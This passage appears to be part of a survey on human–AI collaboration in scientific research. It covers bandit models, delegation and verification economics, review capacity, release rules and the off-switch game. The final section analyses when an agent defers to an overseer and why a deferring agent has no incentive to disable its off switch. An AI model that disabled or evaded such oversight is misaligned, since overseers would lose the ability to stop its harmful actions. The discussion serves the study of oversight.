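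Underestimating a direction is worse than overestimating it. If p₀ is below c and she always picks what looks best, she never tests the direction, so she never learns that she was wrong, and the loss grows with every further project.

Designers of Bayesian optimisation methods have looked for ways to use expert beliefs without this risk. These methods use a statistical model to predict the result of each possible experiment, along with its uncertainty, and choose the next experiment using a score based on both. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, multiply that score by π(x)^(β/n), where π(x) is the expert's probability that the best setting is x, n is the number of experiments so far and β sets how slowly her influence fades. With β = 10, a setting she thinks ten times as likely as another gets ten times the weight at the tenth experiment, but only 1.26 times at the hundredth.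 This schedule is fixed in advance, however, so her influence fades just as fast when she is right.

Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024) instead adjust trust in the expert according to the results. In *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, the expert accepts or rejects proposed experiments. They prove that the search converges at a rate no worse than it would without her, even if her advice is deliberately bad, and that the number of questions she has to answer per experiment falls towards zero. Bad advice can still waste some early experiments, because the guarantee covers only the rate of convergence. This matters to a laboratory that can run only thirty experiments.

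### A simulated drug search

In an earlier paper, *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments*, He, Hua and colleagues (2024) tested an expert working with such a system. They simulated a search through 14,000 peptides whose properties were already in a database. In each of 50 rounds, neural networks proposed up to 100 peptides, and an expert chose 50 of them to "test". Half the proposals were the peptides with the highest search scores, and the other half were the ones with the most uncertain predictions.

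The search score adds a multiple of an uncertainty to the predicted value, much as a confidence bound does. A bandit rule adds the uncertainty that further tests would reduce, but this score adds the noise in the data, which remains however many tests are run. Real exploration therefore had to come from the second list.

In the first task, 148 peptides had all three desired properties. The expert and the algorithm found about 74 of them in 2,500 tests, compared with 42 for the best automatic strategy and about 26 for random testing. According to He and colleagues, their method beat every benchmark by at least 100%, but their table shows leads of 62% to 76% over the best automatic strategy in the three tasks. In a separate comparison, the pair also beat the expert working alone, so it had synergy. When the expert saw the proposals without their scores, the pair's performance fell by more than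 40%, to slightly above her result alone.

The experiment also varied how much the human partner knew. A volunteer with little knowledge of peptides learned the true properties of a random 25%, 75% or 100% of them, and the team found about 30%, 60% and 80% of the targets, respectively. At 25%, the team did no better than the algorithm alone. The volunteer never received false information, so the experiment does not show how a confidently mistaken expert would affect the search.

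The peptides came from published studies, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the expert may have recognised some of them. They ran each condition 20 times, so if the same expert took part each time, she could also have remembered hits from earlier runs.

### Leaving the exploring to others

Sharing results makes each test more useful to the team, but it also gives each member a reason to let someone else run it. Economists study this as strategic experimentation. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, model several players who can each work on a safe project or a risky one. The risky direction is good or bad for everyone. If it is good, breakthroughs arrive at a rate λ, and if it is bad they never arrive, so every year without one makes the direction look worse. Let G be the yearly value of a good direction divided by that of safe work,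 and r the discount rate. N players who maximise their joint payoff should give up when the probability that the direction is good falls to

(r/λ) / (N(G − 1) + (r/λ)G).

Suppose a good direction produces a breakthrough every five years of laboratory work on average, G is 2 and the discount rate is 10%. A single laboratory should give up when the probability that the direction is good falls to 25%. Five laboratories acting together should continue until it falls to 8.3%, because all five benefit from a breakthrough. In the model, five laboratories that each pursue their own interests also stop at 25%. Starting from 50%, they spend at most 5.5 laboratory-years in total on the direction, compared with 12 if they coordinated. They miss a good direction a third of the time, compared with one time in eleven under coordination.

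Bolton and Harris, whose *Strategic Experimentation* (1999) began this literature, found a partial remedy. In their model, a player may explore a little longer because good news would encourage the others to join in. The players still explore less than would be best for the group.

A laboratory can avoid this problem among its own agents by assigning some of them to unpromising directions. But it could recreate the problem by keeping only the agents with the highest individual success rates. A later section covers bandit models of whole scientific communities.

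### Choosing who does the task

The options in a bandit problem can also be the members of the team. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) uses records of past human decisions to route each task to a person or an algorithm. The records show the result of the action the person chose, but not what another action would have achieved.

Consider a past case in which a person chose action a and got reward r. Let d be the probability that the router sends such a case to a person, C the cost of the person's time, π₀ the probability that people chose a in similar cases, and π the probability that the algorithm would. The case then contributes

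d·(r − C) + (1 − d)·r·π/π₀

to the estimated value of the team. If people chose a only a quarter of the time and the algorithm always would, the case counts four times for the algorithm, to make up for the missing ones. If nobody ever chose an action, no weighting can reveal its value, which is a serious limitation when the algorithm's unfamiliar proposals are the interesting ones.

The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the person's choice and the outcome. A scientist's unrecorded knowledge violates this assumption, but that knowledge is often the best reason to involve her.

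In one test, five crowd workers and an algorithm classified text. The published rewards imply that there were about 300 test cases. Each correct answer earned 1, and the cost of any human time was subtracted. One router chose between the algorithm and a random worker, and another could also choose which worker to ask. The last row below is calculated from the best worker's accuracy of 93%.

| Who decides | Human time free | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3 |
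|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 231 | 231 | 231 | 231 |
| A random worker | 250 | 235 | 220 | 160 |
| Router, random worker | 250 | 238 | 240 | 230 |
| Router that also picks the worker | 270 | 257 | 245 | 230 |
| Best worker, every time | 279 | 264 | 249 | 189 |

Gao and colleagues report that the team does better than the first two rows. But it does worse than the best worker wherever human time is cheap, and where human time is expensive, the routers send nearly everything to the algorithm. So the test doesn't show synergy in the sense used here, although the second router did learn to avoid the weakest worker. On another dataset, of image labels, training the router and the algorithm jointly raised the reward from 66.5 for the algorithm alone to 79.2. With a larger network, the gain was smaller, from 77.7 to 86.4, so a better algorithm left less for the person to add.

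### Who should go first

Two members can also take turns on the same task. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) simulates a task as a chain of steps, each adequate (1) or inadequate (0). The next step is adequate if a weighted average of the last few is at least one half. The simulated AI weights these steps equally, while the simulated human gives recent ones more weight. After 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the AI's average is 0.6, so its next step is adequate. With weights of 1 to 5 from oldest to newest, the human's average is (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 0.4, so the human's next step is inadequate.

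Each success or failure makes another of the same kind more likely, so whoever goes second takes over a trend, which the AI tends to continue. The best results in the simulations come from an AI that follows a human who has done well. If the human has done badly, an "AI" that ignores the past and succeeds at random half the time does better than one that continues the trend.

Much of this follows from the set-up. Sen and Jakkaraju identify a strong human by the results of the first half of the task. Those results make up half of the joint score, so a sequence chosen for its good start will look better than one that was not. The two agents also differ only in how they weight the past, so the labels "human" and "AI" could apply to any two searchers that differ in this way.

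They add a small test on 33,860 company mergers, using earlier deals to predict how share prices reacted to later ones. Both approaches tested did worse than a forecast that repeated the past average. Errors were 0.17% larger on average for models built on variables chosen from theory and then refined by an algorithm, and 0.19% larger when the algorithm searched all the variables first and then filtered them. Starting from theory did better, as predicted, but the difference is tiny.

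The peptide experiment found the opposite. Performance was much worse when the person first picked 100 peptides and the algorithm chose 50 of those than when the algorithm proposed and the person chose. A person picking from 14,000 peptides can easily leave out good ones before the algorithm can rank them. Together, the two results suggest letting a person start when she can define a good starting point, and letting the AI start when she can recognise good candidates but cannot look through all the options.

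### Learning where to check

A third kind of option is a task on which people can check the AI's work. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) consider many tasks in which an AI's answers are cheap and people's answers are expensive. They want to estimate an average for each task, such as the share of cell images that show damage. The estimate is the average of the human answers plus a correction. The correction is λ times the difference between the AI's average over all the cases and its average over the cases people also answered.

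Let A be the variance of (human answer − λ × AI answer) at the best λ between 0 and 1. After n human answers, the variance of the estimate is A/n. Ye and colleagues call A the task's rectification difficulty. It measures how unpredictable the AI's errors are, not how large they are. An AI that always answers ten points too high is easy to correct, because one human answer reveals the whole error. A task on which people's own answers vary a lot will get more human checks even if the AI is no worse there.

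If A were known, checking one more answer after the first n would reduce the variance by about A/n². If each task has importance w and cost c per answer, the best next check is on the task with the highest wA/(cn²). For example, suppose two tasks each have w = c = 1 and ten checked answers, but A is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Their scores are 0.04 and 0.01, so the first gets the next check. In the long run, the first gets twice as many checks as the second, because the best number of checks is proportional to √(wA/c).

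In practice A is unknown, and their algorithm, TRD-UCB, learns it while checking:

1. Collect a few human answers for every task.
2. Estimate λ and A for each task from the pairs of human and AI answers.
3. Add a margin ρ to the square root of the estimated A. The margin is larger for tasks with fewer answers.
4. Check the task with the highest w(√A + ρ)²/(cn²), update its estimates and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.

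Suppose one task has an estimated A of 1 after 20 answers, with a margin of 0.5, and another has an estimated A of 0.16 after 10 answers, with a margin of 0.8. The first task would get the next check if the margins were ignored (0.0025 against 0.0016), but the second gets it when they are included (0.0144 against 0.0056), because its low estimate may be due to chance.

Regret here is the extra variance compared with that of a planner who knows every A from the start. For a budget B, it is at most of order (ln B)/B². The total variance shrinks more slowly, as 1/B, so regret soon becomes a negligible part of it. The proof assumes that answers have a limited range, that no task has A = 0 and that the tasks do not change during the checking. It covers a version of the method with cautious margins, whereas the experiments used smaller, tuned ones.

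In a simulation with 100 tasks and 2,000 human answers, the algorithm's variance was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% when every task got the same number of answers. A more realistic test used a survey of 68 questions, with GPT-4.1-mini predicting each respondent's answers. The algorithm matched the accuracy of equal checking with at most 4.5% fewer human answers. Below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, equal checking was more accurate. On yes-or-no questions, a run of identical early answers made a question look easy, so the algorithm gave it few further checks even though the estimate was still wrong. A laboratory with a small budget for review should probably start by spreading it evenly.

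Neither test involved discovery, and the method estimates averages. A laboratory can use it to identify which categories of AI output need more human answers, but it is not designed to detect a single fabricated result in an otherwise sound category.

### How overriding hides the evidence

TRD-UCB gets a human answer and an AI answer for every case it checks. A supervisor who can override an AI often gets much less information. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models someone who supervises a machine in a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to take a biopsy. She is unsure whether the machine is better than she is, and makes the decision that looks best each time. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she goes ahead with the biopsy.

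They show that she may never learn whether the machine is better than she is. She can keep overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it, however many cases she sees, or wrongly come to believe that it is better. She updates her beliefs correctly throughout, so frequent overruling need not come from a prejudice against algorithms.

A laboratory that doesn't test the hypotheses its scientists reject can't tell how good the AI is or how good the scientists' filtering is. Suppose an AI recommends 40 hypotheses, and a scientist vetoes 20 and tests the other 20, of which 12 turn out to be true. The AI was right 65% of the time if 14 of the vetoed hypotheses are also true, but only 35% of the time if 2 are, and her records don't show which.

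To learn how often an AI succeeds, a researcher sometimes has to follow it when she would rather not, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many decisions remain. Suppose she succeeds in 60% of projects on her own and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for the AI. After s successes in n trials, the AI's expected success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so it starts at 50%, rises to 67% after one success and falls to 33% after one failure.

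With three projects left, doing them all herself gives 1.8 expected successes. If she gives the first to the AI, it succeeds half the time. After a failure she does the other two herself, for 1.2. After a success she gives the AI the second project as well, and also the third unless the second fails. Those two projects are then worth 0.667 + (0.667 × 0.75 + 0.333 × 0.6) = 1.367. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 1.367 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.783,

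slightly less than 1.8. With one more project, the trial pays.

| Projects left | Researcher does them all | AI gets the first, then the best choice each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.133 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.783 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.433 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.087 |

A supervisor who looks only at the next project compares the AI's estimated 50% success rate with the alternative's 60% and never tries the AI, however many projects remain. Her estimate therefore stays at 50%. If the AI's true rate is 90%, she misses 30 successes in every hundred projects and can't tell from her results.

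She often has fewer projects left than it seems, because developers may replace the AI before she has finished learning about it. Results from the old version are still evidence about the new one, but they should count for less. The risk of a failure that does lasting harm also makes a trial less attractive, and a later section on when a person should step in models this problem as an oversight game. When a second attempt takes little extra work, she can avoid the sacrifice by doing the project herself and having the AI do it too. In mathematics this may take only the time to check a second proof, but in a laboratory it takes up another place on the bench.

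## How much checking of an agent's work is worth its cost?

An agent can write in minutes an analysis that takes an expert a day to check. Verification, the effort of finding errors in work already done, is worthwhile when errors are common, the checker can find them, and a corrected result is valuable enough to justify the effort. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on for whom, because the person checking usually does all the work but bears only part of the harm from a missed error.

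### A researcher who can delegate and check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker, an AI and the institution that employs the worker. Let the worker be a researcher and the institution her laboratory. She chooses d, the probability that she delegates a task (gives its execution to the AI), and s, the effort she puts into checking the AI's answer. Both lie between 0 and 1. She succeeds with probability p_w by hand, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a. If the AI is wrong, she notices with probability φ(s) and then does the task herself. The chance of success is

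p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w.

The last term is the share of tasks on which she catches an AI error and puts it right. Her expected cost is

c = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w],

where C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. Her payoff is

b·p − ℓ·(1 − p) − c,

where b is what she gains from a success and ℓ what she loses from a failure. The laboratory's payoff has the same form, but with its own b and ℓ, and it counts only a fraction ξ of her cost. She chooses d and s to suit herself, and the laboratory gets whatever follows.

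In the main example of Huang and colleagues, p_w is 0.75, p_a is 0.65 and the AI costs nothing to run. The researcher has b = 8 and ℓ = 6, while the laboratory has b = 14, ℓ = 12 and ξ = 0.3. Checking with effort s costs s and catches an error with probability

φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs),

where α is her ability at checking. Her efficiency at doing the work is β, and doing a task by hand costs her 5(1 − β). With β = 0.5, that is 2.5.

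If she delegates without checking, the success rate falls by 10 percentage points. She loses 1.4 (0.1 × 14) from the missed successes but saves 2.5 in effort, so she prefers to delegate. The laboratory loses 2.6 and values the saved effort at only 0.75, so it would prefer that she not delegate without checking.

Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to her, and the AI errs on 35% of tasks. The first bit of checking therefore brings her 0.35 × 8 × 2α = 5.6α per unit of effort, at a cost of 1. She checks only if α is above 0.18, and then continues until

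5.6α/(1 + 2αs)² = 1.

| Checking ability α | What she does | Effort s | Success | Her payoff | Laboratory's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no AI available) | Works by hand | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | Delegates, checks nothing | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | Delegates and checks | 0.67 | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 1 | Delegates and checks | 0.68 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | Delegates and checks | 0.59 | 83% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

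Huang and colleagues keep α at or below 1 in this example, but the general model allows higher values. The researcher is better off with the AI in every row, but the laboratory is better off only if her α is above about 0.37.

Making a poor checker check harder would not solve the laboratory's problem. With α = 0.1 and the greatest possible effort, she would catch one error in six, and the laboratory's payoff would be 5.7, below the 6.75 it gets when she works by hand. She should therefore not delegate, which leaves her nothing to check. A good checker stops checking earlier than is best for the laboratory. With α = 1, full effort would raise the success rate to 82.5% and the laboratory's payoff from 8.5 to 9.0, but the extra effort isn't worth it to her.

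Huang and colleagues propose that institutions reward checking when they can observe it. With a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, a researcher starts to check at α = 0.14 instead of 0.18. This changes the behavior of researchers between those two values, but the researcher with α = 0.1 still doesn't check.

### How a better checker or a better AI can do harm

If the researcher is more efficient, with β = 0.8, a task done by hand costs her only 1. Delegating without checking is then no longer worthwhile, because it saves 1 and loses 1.4. She delegates only if she can check well enough. As α rises past 0.353, she switches abruptly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and putting effort of 0.75 into checking.

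At that point she is indifferent between the two, but switching from working by hand lowers success from 75% to 74.1% and the laboratory's payoff from 7.2 to 7.0. The payoff stays below 7.2 until α reaches about 0.39. Between 0.353 and 0.39, the laboratory would have been better off with a worse checker, who would have kept working by hand.

The jump occurs because her payoff is linear in d, the share of her work she delegates, so she delegates either nothing or everything. If delegating also reduced her payoff by 0.1d², for instance because a mixed workflow is awkward to manage, she would shift gradually from no delegation to full delegation as α rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Huang and colleagues find that this penalty smooths the change but does not remove the region where the laboratory loses.

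A better AI can do more damage. Take the same efficient researcher with α = 0.1, who works by hand when the AI is 65% accurate. If a new version is 70% accurate, delegating unchecked loses her only 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 and still saves her 1, so she switches. Success falls from 75% to 70%, and the laboratory's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. For someone who doesn't check, this happens whenever the AI's shortfall p_w − p_a lies between

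ξ·C_w/(b_I + ℓ_I) and C_w/(b_W + ℓ_W),

where the subscripts I and W mark the laboratory's and the researcher's stakes. Here the limits are 1.2 and 7.1 percentage points. An AI worse than that leaves her working by hand, and one that comes closer to her own accuracy saves enough effort to satisfy the laboratory too.

The whole loss comes from people who stop working by hand. When someone already delegates, a better AI always raises the laboratory's payoff in this example, even though she checks less because errors are rarer. A laboratory that upgrades its AI should therefore look first at the people who had not been using it.

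### What the model takes for granted

When the researcher catches an error and redoes the task, the model assumes she has her usual 75% chance of success. But tasks that the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If her errors and the AI's have a correlation of 0.2, she succeeds on only 63% of those tasks. With β = 0.5 and α = 1, this lowers the success rate with checking from 80% to 77% and the laboratory's payoff from 8.5 to 7.6.

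The model also has no false alarms, in which the checker rejects a correct answer. If a checker wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct answers and redid those tasks with a 75% chance of success, the overall success rate would fall by 1.6 percentage points (0.65 × 0.1 × 0.25). With a very accurate AI, false alarms could cancel most of the benefit of checking.

The last assumption is that the researcher knows how often the AI is wrong. If the efficient researcher with α = 0.1 believes that a 65% accurate AI is 70% accurate, she delegates, and the laboratory gets 4.9 instead of 7.2. Huang and colleagues show that overestimating the AI widens the region of loss, while underestimating it keeps more people working by hand, which reduces both the losses and the gains.

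They also fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts' labels on all 14 findings in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI, while the AI alone matched them in 14. Average time per case fell from 173 seconds alone to 117 with the AI. They infer from these figures that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on the one-case difference between 14 and 15. They present the exercise as an illustration, and the data are too limited to test the model.

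### More output than people can check

The model treats each task separately, but in practice checking one result leaves less time to check others. A laboratory's review capacity is the amount of AI output its people can check in a given time. In *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), V outputs arrive in a period, each needs L hours of review, and reviewers have C hours in total. They can review every output only if V·L is at most C. Otherwise, they can review only a fraction C/(V·L) of the outputs.

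Suppose agents produce 20 reports a week, and four of them are wrong. A full check of one report takes three hours and catches 75% of errors. Checking every report would take 60 hours a week, but the only reviewer has 30, so coverage is 50%.

She can let a queue form, make shallower checks or check only some reports. With a queue, she can still check every report as thoroughly, but here the queue grows by ten reports a week, so after ten weeks a new report waits ten weeks for its turn. Waits become long even before arrivals reach the number she can check. In the textbook queue with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average time from arrival to finished review is 1/(μ − λ) weeks, where μ is the number of reports she can check in a week and λ is the average number that arrive. With μ = 10, the average time is half a week when λ = 8 and two weeks when λ = 9.5.

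Suppose a shallower check of t hours catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + t) of errors, so that three hours catches 75% and an hour and a half catches 60%. The table's figures apply if she discards every report in which she finds an error.

| Policy | Reports handled per week | Correct reports released | Wrong reports released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checks, the rest wait | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| An hour and a half for each | 20 | 16 | 1.6 |
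| Full checks on a random half, the rest released unread | 20 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Full checks on the half with warning signs, which holds 90% of errors | 20 | 16 | 1.3 |

Shallow checks beat random sampling here because she finds more errors in the first hour of checking a report than in the third. They also beat the queue unless a wrong report does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct one does good. Wrong reports do that much harm in some research, for example when a false result would send a drug into a trial. Random sampling is better than shallow checks if she must spend an hour and a half understanding a report, such as a long proof, before she can find anything wrong with it. Shallow checks then catch no errors, while full checks on a random half of the reports still catch 37.5% of all errors.

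Choosing which drafts to check by warning signs does best in the table, as long as the signs are good. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who checks a draft only if its risk of error exceeds a threshold, and shows that a busier queue raises the threshold. Suppose the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour and a released error costs $2,000. A three-hour check then costs $300 and is worth 0.75 × $2,000 = $1,500 times the probability of an error, so it pays when that probability is above 20%. If each hour of checking also delays other work worth $100, it pays only above 40%. More output from agents can therefore lower the standard of review without anyone deciding to lower it.

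There is some evidence that people check less well when they have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### What happened at a software company

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) The company met the target in the tenth month.

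The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that drew a written human comment therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39), close to the growth in reviewers. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but their approvals without comment doubled. This would be expected if each person can do only so much careful reviewing and extra volume leads only to quicker approvals. The company ended up with all three responses: changes took longer to get through, reviewers looked at many of them less closely, and about a third were merged with no human review.

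The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, since counting reversals misses defects nobody has noticed and code that is hard to maintain. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the study can't isolate its effect exactly.

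Software is well suited to light review because automated tests catch many faults before release, users report others, and a developer can undo a bad change in minutes. A false scientific result may stand for years before someone tries to repeat it, so flat reversal rates in software are weak evidence of what the same cut in review would do to research.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a broader study of public code from 224 organisations that work on AI, found a less clear pattern. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. Among those the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early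 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of changes, including those with no trace of AI.

### Releasing some work unread

A laboratory that cannot check every output needs to know which ones it can safely release without review. TRD-UCB, the checking method in the previous section, identifies which categories of work need more human answers, but not which answers to release. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) offers a method for deciding this in systems where one AI writes an answer, another scores it, and the system tries again if the score is too low. A release rule consists of a passing score and a maximum number of attempts. The system releases the first answer that passes, and a person does the task if none does.

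A high score does not guarantee a good answer, and more attempts give a bad answer more chances to pass. Cho and Sun therefore test the rules on pilot tasks:

1. List a few possible passing scores and fix the largest number of attempts, T.
2. For each pilot task, pick one of the passing scores at random and run the system until an answer passes or the attempts run out. An expert grades every answer that passes. Stop after n graded answers.
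3. For each rule, count the graded answers it would have released, R, and how many of them were wrong, B.
4. Calculate the probability of B or fewer errors among R answers if the true error rate were exactly ε, the highest rate the laboratory will accept. Approve the rule if this probability is small enough, with a stricter standard the more rules there are to test.
5. Of the approved rules, use the one that released the largest share of pilot tasks. If the test approves none, people do every task.

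With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε among the answers it releases. The laboratory picks δ in advance. The guarantee holds for any number of graded answers and doesn't depend on how the AI works or whether its scores are informative. If there are too few graded answers or the scores are uninformative, the rule releases fewer answers.

Suppose there is only one rule to test, and ε and δ are both 5%. The laboratory can approve it after 59 graded answers with no errors, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. It needs 93 answers if one is wrong, and 124 if two are. With five passing scores and up to three attempts, the laboratory can approve the three-attempt rule for one passing score after 112 answers with no errors. But the pilot tasks are spread over the five scores, so getting 112 answers for one score takes about 560 graded answers if the scores are equally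 common.

The number of expert-graded answers needed to approve an AI depends mainly on how far its true error rate lies below the limit. Under one rule with a 5% limit, an AI that errs 1% of the time has an 87% chance of approval after 124 graded answers, while one that errs 4% of the time needs roughly 2,700 for an 80% chance. Cho and Sun prove that, for any method, the number of expert grades must grow in proportion to 1/Δ² as the margin Δ below the limit shrinks, however many unchecked runs of the AI the laboratory adds.

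In a case study on financial reports, the share of questions that the AI could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts graded more pilot answers, which still left about three quarters of the questions for people to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well under the 5% limit. Simpler rules, which released answers with consistently high scores, either exceeded that limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

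The guarantee requires new tasks to come from the same source as the pilot tasks, and the AI to stay the same. Both conditions are hard to meet in research, because the questions change as the work advances and laboratories replace their models every few months. The method also counts all errors equally and assumes the expert's grade is correct. Cho and Sun note that grading a mathematical proof may take substantial mathematical work. The method seems best suited to the routine parts of discovery, such as extracting measurements from papers or classifying images, where a laboratory can collect hundreds of comparable answers.

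### Checking research that agents wrote

The closest test of checking a whole project comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. At least one author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

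The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. They objected to poorly justified data and experiments, and to sweeping conclusions drawn from a few failed attempts. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, and each used less than half of its budget for model use. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

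AI reviewers read the agents' drafts repeatedly, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In the formula of Huang and colleagues, catching an error has value only if the rework succeeds. More rounds of checking would have added little here, because the checking already worked reasonably well and the problem was the rework.

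It is also hard to judge how good the AI reviewers were, because Kirgis and colleagues thought both papers deserved rejection, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. They acknowledge this problem, along with the small sample and the fact that the graders had already answered the questions their own way and knew an AI had written the papers. Newer models may do better. Still, the result suggests checking an agent's choice of data and experiments before its code. People may not expect this, since nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted how the agents would fail thought they would get stuck on engineering errors.

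How long such a check takes depends on what the agent leaves behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) audited what the developers of 24 automated research systems had made public. The developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. They had reported some novelty check for 38% as well, though this figure is rougher because the two coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. The audit covers disclosure and doesn't show how many of the systems' findings are false. But a reviewer without logs has to reconstruct a run before judging it, which makes every check longer and leaves time for fewer of them.

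Mathematics has the best tools for checking work with little effort, yet even there people have fallen behind on checking. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) discusses OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems, at different stages of verification. Some entries were later revised or withdrawn. Software can confirm that a formal proof follows from its stated assumptions, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

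Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that an unchecked claim does no harm while everyone treats it as provisional, and that the "verification debt" of their title arises when someone builds on it. This suggests checking a claim when the expected time lost to redoing later work exceeds the time the check would take. Suppose a lemma has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check that is certain to find any error takes three hours, and each later result that uses the lemma would take 20 hours to redo. With one later result planned, the expected loss from not checking is two hours, so the check can wait. With three planned, the expected loss is six hours, so the mathematician should check the lemma first. Most of the 700 manuscripts may never need a full human check, but the few that others want to build on do.

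## When should an agent ask, and when should a person step in?

Checking an agent's finished work comes too late to prevent a bad action. A person who steps in earlier can stop one, but each interruption takes time, and she may stop a good action by mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice in its simplest form. An agent is considering an action but is uncertain of the action's value to the person it works for. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

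Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off gives 0, and acting gives an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An overseer who always knows which case she is facing allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so deferring to her gives 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such an overseer is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either way. They were interested in safety, because an agent that reasons this way has no incentive to disable its off switch. The same calculation also shows when an agent should ask. In this example, asking raises the expected value by 4, so it is worthwhile if consulting the overseer loses less than that.

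### Overseers who make mistakes

An overseer who errs at rate ε blocks that share of the good actions and allows that share of the bad ones. Deferring to her gives

8(1 − ε) − 4ε = 8 − 12ε,

which is more than 4 only if ε is below one third. If each review costs k, the limit falls to (4 − k)/12. With k = 1 she can be wrong at most a quarter of the time, and with k = 4 even a perfect overseer adds nothing. A better agent also lowers the limit, just as a better AI leaves less room for overrides. If the action is good 95% of the time, an overseer whose reviews cost nothing must err less than 9.5% of the time.

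Excessive caution can cancel the whole benefit of oversight. An overseer who blocks every bad action and half of the good ones gives 0.5 × 8 = 4, the same as having none.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the overseer allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β = 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and blocks the bad one 88% of the time, and deferring gives about 5.4. If the agent's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, deferring beats the agent's best alternative by

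Δ = σ²·s − |μ|·c.

Here c is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is what her knowledge adds, and the second is the loss that would result if she overruled the agent just as often but at random.

For a normal belief with the same mean (4) and standard deviation (12) as the gamble above, a perfect overseer gives Δ = 4.53 − 1.48 = 3.05. An overseer who decides by coin toss gives Δ = 0 − 2 = −2, so the agent should not ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

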